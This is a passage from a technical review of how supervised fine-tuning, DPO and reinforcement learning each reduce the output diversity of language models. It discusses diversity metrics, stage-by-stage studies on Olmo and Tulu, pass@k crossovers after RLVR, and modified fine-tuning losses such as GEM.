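The methods that improved coverage with little or no loss of precision changed something besides the direction of the KL. DPH-RL used rehearsal on stored answers, and the corrected penalty in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* accounted for later tokens. Jensen–Shannon outperformed forward KL on GPT-2 largely because its gradients were less noisy. Forward KL can preserve coverage, as the corollary predicts, but reverse KL can too if $\beta$ is large enough. The success of forward KL therefore does not show that reverse KL caused the loss of diversity.

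## How much diversity each training stage removes

Premise 4 is that models lose their variety at the preference-tuning stage and not earlier. Testing this requires copies of one model saved after each training stage and a way to score how varied their answers are. In the experiments that allow this comparison, supervised fine-tuning often accounts for a large part of the loss, and sometimes for nearly all of it. The share depends on the training data, the task, and what the researchers count as variety.

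### Measures of variety

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, distinguish variety within a prompt from variety across prompts. They measure the first by sampling 16 answers to each prompt, scoring the variety of each set, and averaging the scores over 500 prompts. They measure the second by taking one answer to each prompt and scoring the 500 answers as a single set. A model that always gives the same answer to a question has no variety within prompts, which is the kind lost in diversity collapse, but it can still have plenty across them.

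The simplest scores count wording. An n-gram is a run of $n$ tokens, and a set of answers has varied wording if few of its n-grams repeat. Longer texts repeat more by chance, so researchers often use expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD). If a set contains $T$ n-grams, $U$ of them different, and the vocabulary has $V$ tokens, then

$$\mathrm{EAD} = \frac{U}{V\left(1 - (1 - 1/V)^T\right)}$$

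The denominator is the expected number of different items in $T$ random draws from the vocabulary. EAD does not account for paraphrase, so five rewordings of one joke can score as high as five different jokes. It also falls when a model repeats itself within a single answer.

To compare meanings, researchers use an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The embedding distance of a set is 1 minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of answers. The Vendi score uses the same similarities to estimate how many different answers there are. It puts the cosines for $K$ answers in a $K \times K$ matrix, divides the matrix by $K$, and takes the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which sum to 1:

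$$\mathrm{Vendi} = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

The score is 1 if all the answers are identical and $K$ if they are all unrelated. Four made-up sets of 16 answers show how the two measures differ:

| Set of 16 answers | Embedding distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| Two unrelated groups of eight identical answers | 0.53 | 2.0 |
| Every pair has a cosine of 0.47 | 0.53 | 7.7 |
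| Fifteen identical answers and one unrelated | 0.13 | 1.3 |
| Every pair has a cosine of 0.88 | 0.12 | 1.9 |

The first two sets have the same embedding distance, although one has two clear modes and the other has no clusters. Their Vendi scores differ, but a score near 2 does not imply two modes, since 16 close paraphrases of one idea can also produce it.

Natural language inference (NLI) diversity uses a classifier to check whether one answer implies or contradicts another, and is high when the answers disagree. Entropy doesn't require a second model, but the usual per-token version measures uncertainty about the next token, not the whole answer. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, an earlier stage-by-stage study, measured variety at both levels and found that SFT and reward-based tuning affect them differently.

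Most of these scores can fall when only errors disappear, as entropy does in the example with answers A, B and C. If a model gives the same correct answer eight times and eight unrelated wrong answers, the embedding distance is 0.77. If training then makes all 16 answers correct and identical, the distance drops to 0. Scoring only the correct answers avoids this, because the distance is then 0 both before and after training.

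### Three training routes from one base model

The most direct test of premise 4 comes from Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* They used Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers publish a checkpoint after every stage, and compared 13 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters. All of them descend from the same base model, by three routes:

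- The Think models write out their reasoning before answering. Their SFT data are about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two teacher models, and DPO and reinforcement learning follow.
- The Instruct models answer directly. They go through the same three kinds of training, but their SFT data come from a wider range of sources.
- The RL-Zero models skip SFT and DPO. Reinforcement learning starts straight from the base model.

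Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, which included summaries, programs, mathematics, stories and questions on contested topics. They removed the written reasoning and scored only the final answers. This table gives the average change in embedding distance, in points, with the base model at 100:

| | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
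| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93 |

SFT accounts for the whole net loss of diversity in the Think line and more than half of the loss in the Instruct line. If premise 4 were true, the SFT column would be close to zero. SFT minimises forward KL, so the largest falls came with the objective that is supposed to be mass-covering. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the steeper fall in the Think line to its narrow SFT data. Similarly, in the Tulu 3 models that Zhang and colleagues tested on poems, about 70% of the drop had occurred by the end of SFT.

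The strongest support for the popular explanation comes from the Instruct line, where DPO removed 23 of the 62 remaining points. Karouzos and colleagues explain the contrast with the Think line partly by reverse KL. They describe DPO as mode-seeking by construction, and suggest that it had little effect on the Think model because the preferred and rejected answers were both already near the same mode. The data fit this explanation, but they also fit others. DPO's loss is not a reverse KL to the target when the model cannot match that target, and the two lines used different preference pairs.

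The reinforcement learning stage used a version of GRPO without a KL penalty, so premise 1 does not apply to it. Its average effect was small, but some individual changes were large. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it lowered the Instruct model's diversity by 37 points. In the Think line, it raised semantic diversity on most tasks, mainly code and summaries. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that dropping the penalty let the policy recover modes that SFT and DPO had suppressed. However, they had no run with a penalty for comparison, and in Wang and colleagues' path-finding experiments, the runs that collapsed were those without a penalty.

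The 93% for RL-Zero is limited evidence that reinforcement learning is harmless to diversity, because this training also did little for accuracy, and a model that has barely changed will keep most of its variety. On GSM8K, the RL-Zero models answered 50% to 61% of problems correctly at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the final Think model. The type of reward made some difference. Models trained on instruction-following kept 99% of the base model's diversity on average, and those trained on code kept 88%.

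### Varied words, similar meanings

The models mostly lost diversity of meaning. Averaged over tasks, the embedding distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the Think model and 0.11 in the Instruct model, and the Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. EAD stayed level or rose. On story prompts, the Think model's EAD rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Part of the rise in EAD may come from the base model repeating itself within answers, but a researcher who counted only distinct n-grams would have concluded that tuning made the stories more varied.

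Readers may well still prefer the tuned models' stories. A language model judge chose them over the base model's more than 97% of the time. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all of the base model's variety in stories but won only about half of their comparisons with it.

Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before answering makes a model's answers more alike. When they forced the Think models to skip the reasoning, accuracy dropped by 8% on instruction-following and by as much as 32% on mathematics and code, but the answers were hardly more varied. They concluded that the loss of diversity comes from the model's weights and not from the format of the answer.

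The Instruct line's SFT stage started from the Think model after SFT, not from the base model. That stage raised diversity from 38 to 62, so the −38 in the table is the combined effect of two rounds of SFT. This is further evidence against blaming reverse KL, since SFT on broader data recovered variety that SFT on narrower data had removed. But because of this starting point, the two lines differ in both training history and data, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

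All models ran at a temperature of 0.6, although Olmo's developers recommend 1.0 for the base model. The base model would probably have scored higher at the recommended setting, which would change the size of the diversity losses and perhaps how they are divided between training stages. All 13 checkpoints also belong to one model family and are the same size.

### How much of the drop is fewer mistakes

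On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues compared the drop in embedding distance among all answers with the drop among correct ones. The second is the part that removing errors cannot explain:

| Task | Part of the drop that remains among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Following explicit instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
| Mathematics, three benchmarks | 57–64% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 38% |
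| Short programs (HumanEval) | under 10% |

Training towards the filtered base model would remove the errors whichever KL divergence it used, so only the remaining loss of diversity could be evidence that a divergence drops good modes.

The correct-only score needs at least two correct answers to a problem, so problems that a model rarely solves drop out of that model's average. The Vendi score also tends to rise with the number of answers. On GSM8K, the base model had a score of 1.7 with about 8.5 correct answers per problem, while the tuned models had scores of 1.3 to 1.6 with about 15. Because the tuned models had more correct answers, the true gap is probably wider.

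A text embedding may not be sensitive enough for code. Karouzos and colleagues also compared the syntax trees of correct programs, on a scale where 0 means identical structure. The Think model scored 0.53 on HumanEval, which they contrast with 0.89 for the base and RL-Zero models on MBPP. Scores from different benchmarks aren't directly comparable, but these suggest that more than 10% of the narrowing on programs could be real.

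The narrowing reduces what a user gains from repeated sampling. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised accuracy on GSM8K by 24 points for the base model and by 0.4 for the Think model. Much of this difference arises because the Think model was already right 93% of the time. Two models that each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems provide a fairer comparison. Majority voting raised accuracy by 15 points for an RL-Zero model and by 7 for a Think model with its reasoning suppressed. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied.

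### RLHF on summaries, and a stronger penalty

Kirk and colleagues published the best-known evidence that RLHF itself reduces diversity. They trained the original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA to summarise Reddit posts, first by SFT and then by RLHF with $\beta = 0.05$. RLHF produced better summaries, but the 16 it generated for each post were much more alike, in both wording and embeddings, than the SFT model's. NLI diversity hardly changed. Diversity across summaries of different posts fell much less than diversity within each set of 16.

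This is a real loss at the preference-tuning stage, as premise 4 requires. But the comparison starts from the SFT model, so it does not show how much diversity SFT had already removed. Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful differences in diversity in preliminary tests on general instruction-following models. They suspect that their measures, which suit short texts, do not work well on long answers.

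They then tried penalties of 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0, expecting a stronger penalty to preserve more of the SFT model's variety. Stronger penalties preserved less, and the summaries were generally worse as well. This probably reflects a problem in training and is weak evidence that the reverse-KL penalty causes the loss. As $\beta$ grows, the optimal policy approaches the SFT model, which was the more varied of the two, so a policy that loses variety under a strong penalty is most likely far from its optimum.

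In later experiments on both path-finding and Lean, however, models trained with a penalty kept more variety than those trained without one.

### Random numbers and games

Tasks that require a model to be unpredictable can measure variety without embeddings. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) test Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters on such tasks, along with several tuned versions, including the Tulu 3 models.

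In two games, the opponent could see the model's probabilities for its next move and played the best reply. A player who chooses at random cannot be exploited, and would average 0 at rock-paper-scissors and about 71 at a version of hide-and-seek with seven hiding places. The scores are the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost:

| | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
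|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | −22 | −25 | −35 | −40 |
| Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | −15 | −21 | −34 | −34 |
| Hide-and-seek, 8B | 34 | −18 | −50 | −55 |
| Hide-and-seek, 70B | 51 | 6 | −30 | −34 |

In hide-and-seek, SFT accounted for slightly more than half of the total loss of diversity. In rock-paper-scissors, it accounted for only a fifth to a third, and DPO removed the most diversity at both model sizes. Premise 4 is therefore roughly right for one game but not the other, even though the models are the same.

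When West and Potts asked models for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the tuned models gave 7 far too often. By a chi-squared measure, they deviated from an even spread roughly ten times as much as the base model or more, and the SFT version deviated least among them. The base model also gave 7 most often, so tuning exaggerated an existing preference. Raters who favour familiar text would produce this effect, as would training that reinforces common answers faster than rare ones, so the result does not show that reverse KL is the cause.

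As with verbalized sampling, some of the ability to produce varied output remains after training. When asked for ten numbers at once, the 70-billion-parameter Tulu models spread them more evenly than the base model did, though they repeated numbers less often than would be expected by chance.

West and Potts also had people judge four small poetry contests between the 70-billion-parameter base model and two tuned versions. The base model wrote the most original poem in all four and the most pleasant one in none. The judges' overall preferences had a rank correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. A reward model trained on preferences like these would not reward originality, so the target itself would be narrower.

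### Similar answers from different models

Different models can also give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models answer each of 100 open-ended requests from real conversations 50 times. Within a single model, the average cosine similarity of answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family produced identical mottos for a self-help page. The 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight different models on average.

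Reverse KL alone would not make separately trained models agree. If a target has two equally good modes and each model keeps only one, different models should often keep different ones. They agree only if something favors the same mode in all of them, such as shared training data, similar rewards or a preference already in the base models. Jiang and colleagues leave the cause open but mention shared data and training on other models' output as possibilities. They did not follow the models through their training stages, so their results are not direct evidence for or against premise 4.

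The size of the effect is in dispute. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that any two answers to the same request have similar embeddings because they share a topic, a language and a format. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, the median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of pairs exceeded 0.8, depending on how the researchers decided which ideas were different. In the original data, 61% of all pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. The models' answers are therefore more alike than answers expressing different ideas would be, but by much less than a comparison with answers to unrelated requests suggests.

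The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time, where the answers appeared to form two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label 2,150 answers from the original study, and found that 90% contained the river and only 3% a weaver. The rest used other images, such as thieves, fires and trains. The researchers do not dispute that the answers concentrate on one image, but they note that time was among the least varied of 12 topics they tried.

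Nobody knows how varied people's answers to the same requests would be. A model that often compares time to a river may be reproducing a human habit, since the metaphor is ancient. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers through crowdsourcing, but did not use the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

Their own measurements cover 15 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The newest are Claude Opus 4.6 and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the OpenAI models are from the older GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families. The average similarity within a model was 0.805, about the same as in the original study, so newer models were not noticeably more varied by this measure. The companies do not publish the base versions of these models, so outsiders cannot measure how much diversity each training stage removed.

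Rewording the prompt helped somewhat. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings, such as telling the model it is a poet who avoids clichés. With the strongest, the most common idea's share fell from 48% of classifiable answers to about 35%. But the labeller could not classify around 40% of the new answers, up from 20%, and the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a change that was not statistically significant.

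### Pass@k after RLVR

For problems with checkable answers, researchers debate whether RLVR makes a model unable to solve problems its base model could solve. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions on mathematics, code and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts. During training, pass@1 rose while pass@256 fell.

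Given many attempts, a base model could guess the final number without solving the problem, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in GSM8K. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 problems it had answered correctly, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Coding problems are also hard to solve by guessing, since a program has to pass a set of tests.

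The popular explanation does not fit these results well. With 0/1 rewards, a model that matched the RLHF target would never have a lower pass@k than its base model, so a trained model that does has not reached the target. The base model also overtook a model trained with DAPO, which has no KL penalty. The gap between the trained model's pass@1 and the base model's pass@256 was similar across six reinforcement learning algorithms, which in their usual forms differ in whether and how they apply the penalty.

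Several papers from 2026 examine when the crossover happens. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) tests for it with confidence bands over the whole curve, using 1,060 new competition problems and answers of up to 32,000 tokens. It confirms a crossover in two models with 1.5 billion parameters, somewhere between about 11 and 63 attempts, but finds none in two models with 7 billion. The effect is therefore less general than Yue and colleagues' results suggested.

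The same paper finds that training can have very different effects on problems that were equally difficult for the base model. Some become several times easier, while on a minority the model keeps giving the same wrong answer. A small change in a low success rate has a large effect at high $k$. If the base model solves a problem in 2% of attempts, it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. If training lowers the 2% to 0.1%, that chance falls to 12%.

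*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) gives a similar diagnosis. On problems at the edge of the model's ability, a limited number of samples can commit the policy to the wrong mode. This resembles the rich-get-richer process that Lochab and colleagues describe, except that the answer being reinforced is incorrect. Easy problems benefit from the same sharpening, so the paper argues against applying one level of entropy control to all prompts. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) instead treats the problem as one of training for too long.

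Other researchers have reported long reinforcement learning runs with no crossover, in which the trained model stayed ahead of the base model. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) reconciles the two findings with a theorem. A crossover must occur at high $k$ if training takes probability away from a densely populated tail of problems that the base model rarely solves, and does not occur otherwise. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains in both pass@1 and pass@256 over Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models. Its method adds teacher guidance on problems near or beyond the model's limit, so the policy no longer depends only on solutions it can find itself.

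SFT affects pass@k and embedding distance differently. In controlled runs on 3,000 new problems with up to 4,096 attempts, *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* finds that GRPO's pass@k is below the base model's from about 200 attempts onwards, while SFT's stays above it throughout. Yue and colleagues also found that distillation from a stronger teacher, a form of SFT, can extend the range of problems a model solves. A model can learn from its teacher to solve more problems and still write much more uniform answers to each one. Premise 4 therefore holds better for the loss of rare solutions than for the loss of varied meaning. In the controlled runs, the loss of rare solutions appears at the reinforcement learning stage, but Karouzos and colleagues measured much of the loss of varied meaning before any preference tuning began.

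## Narrowing from supervised fine-tuning and pretraining

The stage-by-stage figures from Karouzos and colleagues show most of the loss of variety at SFT, and other measurements agree. This is unexpected, because SFT minimises the forward KL from its demonstrations to the policy. Forward KL is zero-avoiding, so SFT should leave models too spread out, with some probability on bad answers between the good ones. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned six models of 8 to 14 billion parameters on Alpaca, a public set of instructions with demonstrations. They measured how much the wording of answers to the same prompt overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 100. On short writing prompts, the overlap was between 8 and 32 before fine-tuning and between 36 and 47 afterwards.

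### Why a mass-covering loss can narrow a model

SFT trains a model to match the distribution that the demonstrations come from. The loss has no term for the base model's variety or for the range of answers people would give. If the demonstrator writes only rhymed poems, a policy that matches the distribution of those poems has a forward KL of zero, and putting any probability on haiku would raise it.

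Many demonstrations come from a few sources, such as the two teacher models used for Olmo 3 Think. UltraFeedback, a popular training set, includes answers by GPT-4 and the Llama 2 chat models, which had already been tuned. A student that imitates such teachers perfectly also inherits any narrowness they have.

The data may also contain only one answer per prompt. The loss for that prompt is $-\log \pi(y)$, which is lowest when the answer has all the probability. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, give an example in which four possible next tokens have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the demonstration contains the third. A single training step raises the third token's score by 0.8 and lowers the others by 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. If the demonstration is "I like coffee", then "tea" loses probability along with nonsensical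 continuations. In pretraining, other documents that mention liking tea would raise its probability, but a small set of demonstrations may contain no such examples.

Finally, there may be too few demonstrations. Suppose a target has ten equally likely answers, and a policy exactly reproduces the frequencies in a random sample of five. The policy will miss at least half of the answers, and usually more, because the sample will usually contain repeats.

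### The model first blamed on RLHF

Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) did much to connect the loss of diversity with RLHF. The post compares text-davinci-002, an instruction-following model from OpenAI, with an older base model. When asked whether bugs are real, text-davinci-002 almost always replied that there is no one answer, and it gave many of the tokens a probability above 99%. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 100, it strongly favoured 97, while the base model's choices were spread fairly evenly. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the text became incoherent.

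The original title ended with "due to RLHF", but the author changed it after hearing from several sources that OpenAI had not used RLHF for text-davinci-002. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* supports the correction. It reports that OpenAI made text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and highly rated model samples, and used RLHF only for its successor, text-davinci-003.

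The best-known early example of "RLHF mode collapse" came from a model trained with a forward-KL loss. However, its training data included only highly rated samples, which shifts the target towards high reward, much as RLHF does. The models that wrote those samples may also have already produced narrow outputs.

A follow-up post from Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, repeated the number test on text-davinci-003, an RLHF model. The model did not settle on 97, and the base model did not consistently have the highest entropy across four prompts. The post suggests that the KL penalty in RLHF kept the model near its starting point, whereas ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such penalty.

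Commenters objected that text-davinci-003 was clearly the narrower model in use. One reported that it produced only greeting-card verse when asked for Japanese poetry, while text-davinci-002 varied its topics and forms. They also pointed out that a model can vary its wording and still end every story the same way, which single-token entropy would miss. The number test is a fair measure for one-token answers but shows little about poems. It is evidence that supervised training can narrow a model, but it doesn't show that RLHF is harmless.

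### Collision probability

If narrowing comes from the data, a model's variety should be compared with the variety of its target. Skobelev, Fithian and Han do this in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*. Their measure is the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical:

$$C(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)^2$$

The inverse of the collision probability $C(\pi)$ is the number of equally likely answers that would give the same collision probability. The collision ratio is $R = C(\pi)/C(p)$, where $\pi$ is the model's distribution and $p$ is the target. A ratio above 1 means the model repeats itself more than the target does, and a ratio below 1 means it is more varied than the target. For a target of $(0.5, 0.5)$ and a model distribution of $(0.9, 0.1)$, the ratio is $0.82/0.5 = 1.64$. Long answers almost never match exactly,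 so for those the measure is the average of a similarity score $k(y, y')$ between 0 and 1.

Training on a different sample of demonstrations would give a different policy. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy from one run and $b = \mathbb{E}[\hat\pi] - p$ the average error over many runs. The average of a squared quantity is the square of its average plus its variance, so

$$\mathbb{E}[C(\hat\pi)] - C(p) = \underbrace{\sum_y \mathrm{Var}(\hat\pi(y))}_{\text{variance}} + \underbrace{\sum_y b(y)^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{2\sum_y p(y)\,b(y)}_{\text{alignment}}$$

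Variance and squared bias are never negative, so they can only make the model look narrower. Alignment is positive if the average error adds probability to answers that are already common in the target, and negative if it takes probability away from them. With a target of $(0.7, 0.3)$, for example:

| Policies from different runs | Variance | Squared bias | Alignment | Collision gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
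| (0.8, 0.2) or (0.6, 0.4), equally often | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | +0.02 |
| Always (0.9, 0.1) | 0 | 0.08 | +0.16 | +0.24 |
| Always (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.08 | −0.16 | −0.08 |

In the first row, the policies match the target on average, but their samples still collide too often. The policy that copies five demonstrations from a target with ten equally likely answers is a more extreme case. It is also unbiased, but its expected collision probability is 0.28 instead of 0.1, so $R = 2.8$.

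Skobelev and colleagues measured all three terms by training 10,000 small transformers on each of two artificial languages with known probabilities. In one language, the models started from random weights, and their output was too varied with the least data and too narrow at most larger sample sizes. In the other, the models started out concentrated on a few common tokens, yet the alignment term never accounted for more than 31% of the excess collisions. With 500 training sequences, these models' samples collided about 4.5 times as often as the target's, almost entirely because of variance between runs.

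The size of the gap also has a limit:

$$|C(\pi) - C(p)| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi)}$$

A collision probability is the average of a score between 0 and 1 over independent pairs of answers, so two collision probabilities differ by at most the total variation between the two distributions over pairs. This total variation is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$ by Pinsker's inequality. The two answers in a pair are independent, so the KL for pairs is twice the KL for single answers, and the bound becomes the square root of the single-answer KL. The proof also works with a similarity score in place of exact matches.

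A policy with a small enough forward KL to its target therefore has nearly the right amount of variety. Total variation is symmetric, so the same argument gives a bound of $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p)}$ for reverse KL. The policy therefore can't lose much variety if its KL to the target is small enough in either direction.

The bound is much less useful for long answers because the KL adds up over tokens. With an average KL of 0.01 per token, a 200-token answer has a total KL of 2, which gives a bound of 1.4. Collision probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so this bound is uninformative.

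### Fine-tuning on what people said

Skobelev and colleagues then fine-tuned four small instruction-tuned models on answers from the General Social Survey (GSS), the World Values Survey (WVS) and the American National Election Studies (ANES). Each prompt describes a demographic group and lists a question's answer options, and each training example gives one respondent's choice. For the human collision probability, they counted how often two different people in the same group chose the same option. These are the median collision ratios before fine-tuning:

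| | GSS | WVS | ANES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.28 | 2.92 | 2.53 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.11 | 2.42 | 2.05 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 1.61 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.99 | 1.04 | 1.10 |

After training on the largest sets, all twelve medians were between 0.99 and 1.02. With early stopping, about 3,000 examples were enough to bring every median within 10% of the human level. Small training sets made Qwen3.5 2B worse, raising its ratio on the GSS from 0.99 to 2.22, but the ratio came back down with larger sets.

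A correct collision ratio does not guarantee correct answers, since $(0.9, 0.1)$ and $(0.1, 0.9)$ collide equally often. But the answers also moved closer to the human ones, with the median total variation from the human distribution falling from between 0.32 and 0.76 to between 0.06 and 0.11. The median forward KL ended between 0.01 and 0.05. That allows a collision gap as large as 0.1 to 0.2, but the median gap was only 0.02 to 0.03. The ratios stayed close to 1, at 1.03 to 1.08, when the comparison used only respondents whose answers were not used for training or for choosing when to stop.

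The experiment on programs used CodeNet, a collection of human solutions to coding problems, and compared programs by their syntax trees. The median ratios started between 0.74 and 1.64, with both Qwen models too varied and both Gemma models too narrow. Fine-tuning on human solutions moved all four towards 1. The human programs were all accepted solutions, while the models' programs only had to be valid Python, so some of the Qwen models' extra variety may have been mistakes.

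These results show that SFT does not always narrow a model. Three of the four models gave much less varied survey answers than people did, and training with a forward-KL loss restored the variety. This training differed from ordinary instruction tuning in its demonstrations, which recorded many people's answers to the same questions.

### Changing the supervised loss

Developers rarely have many human answers to each prompt, so some researchers change the loss instead. GEM, the method that Li and colleagues propose, changes which tokens give up probability to the demonstrated one. The standard loss lowers each other token's score in proportion to its probability $\pi$. GEM uses a sharpened version of those probabilities, proportional to $\pi^{1/\beta}$ with $\beta$ between 0 and 1. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the penalty in RLHF.) With their setting of 0.7, the scores in the four-token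 example change as follows:

| Probability before | Standard loss | GEM |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.40 | −0.46 |
| 0.3 | −0.30 | −0.31 |
| 0.2 (demonstrated) | +0.80 | +0.83 |
| 0.1 | −0.10 | −0.06 |

Compared with the standard loss, GEM takes more of the probability from the demonstrated token's strongest rivals and less from unlikely tokens. Its updates also shrink sooner as the demonstrated token becomes more likely. When that token has a probability of 0.9 and a single rival has 0.1, the standard loss raises the demonstrated token's score by 0.10 per step, and GEM raises it by 0.04.

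Li and colleagues prove that the optimum is proportional to $p^\beta$, a flattened version of the data distribution, and that it minimises the *reverse* KL to the data minus an entropy bonus. Because of that bonus, the loss with the mode-seeking divergence is the one that preserves diversity here. Klypa and Cherednichenko show that GEM has the same gradient as the standard loss applied to the sharpened probabilities. If training converged, GEM would give the same result as sampling an ordinary SFT model at temperature $1/0.7 \approx 1.4$.

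If a prompt has only one demonstration, however, $p^\beta$ still puts all the probability on it, so GEM can preserve variety only by approaching the optimum more slowly.

In their main experiment, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback. The model's output entropy was 0.42 with the standard loss and 0.76 with GEM. On HumanEval, GEM raised pass@100 from 75.5% to 82.5%, while single-attempt accuracy stayed nearly the same (32.6% compared with 32.7%). GEM also reduced the average drop on six general benchmarks from 1.5 points to 0.3.

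Klypa and Cherednichenko compared GEM with their own loss, TOFU, which also gives extra weight to demonstrated tokens that the model still considers unlikely. The table shows the overlap in wording on short prompts for three models that had been through pretraining only, with a quality score out of 5 in brackets:

| | Before SFT | Standard loss | GEM | TOFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 12B | 12.7 (3.8) | 44.5 (4.2) | 27.7 (4.1) | 21.2 (4.0) |
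| OLMo 2 13B | 13.9 (3.8) | 45.0 (4.3) | 27.0 (4.1) | 21.3 (4.1) |
| Pythia 12B | 8.4 (2.6) | 35.9 (3.8) | 17.6 (3.5) | 16.1 (3.5) |

Both methods avoided more than half of the increase in overlap but slightly reduced quality. TOFU also did best on NoveltyBench, which counts differences in meaning. In mathematics, GEM raised the share of Minerva problems that models solved at least once, but lowered that share on GSM8K by 4 to 6 points for all three models tested.

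*SED-SFT* (2026) is more selective. It adds a term that encourages diversity only where the model's few most likely tokens together hold less than a set share of the probability, so the term doesn't affect tokens with no real alternative.

### Whether the sameness is already in the base model

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that the narrowing starts before any tuning. In their view, a base model already favours certain answers, and SFT only reveals and strengthens them. They first measured the average cosine similarity between 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from *Artificial Hivemind*:

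| | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

They interpret this as convergence already strong after SFT, with only modest increases later. This interpretation fits Olmo better than Tulu. If Schaeffer and colleagues' baseline of 0.70 to 0.72 for answers with different ideas applies here, the Tulu models were barely above it after SFT, and most of their excess similarity came from DPO. The comparison also leaves out the base models, so it cannot show how much SFT added.

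For their main experiments, Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors of the form "[topic] is a [vehicle]", where the vehicle is what the topic is compared to. They tested the model on time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope, none of which was a topic in the 30 metaphors. The model still produced some vehicles more often than others, including rivers for time and photographs for nostalgia. On average, the most common vehicle for a topic appeared in 39% of the metaphors.

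They then added one metaphor per topic to the training data and trained the model again. The share of the new metaphor's vehicle rose to between 48% and 92% when that vehicle was already the most common, but reached only 1% to 12% when it was the sixth most common. The model never used the vehicles from food metaphors, such as "Time is a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon", even though the test prompt matched the training prompt word for word and the model went through the data 14 times. Adding these metaphors did lower the average share of the most common vehicle from 39% to 32%. When the researchers trained all the weights instead of a small add-on, the model still never used the food vehicles.

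Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can amplify convergence but not introduce it. Their follow-up weakens this conclusion, because the model learned the sandwich metaphor once the data contained five to seven copies, less than 1% of a small dataset. A teacher model that uses the same metaphor every time could easily supply more than that.

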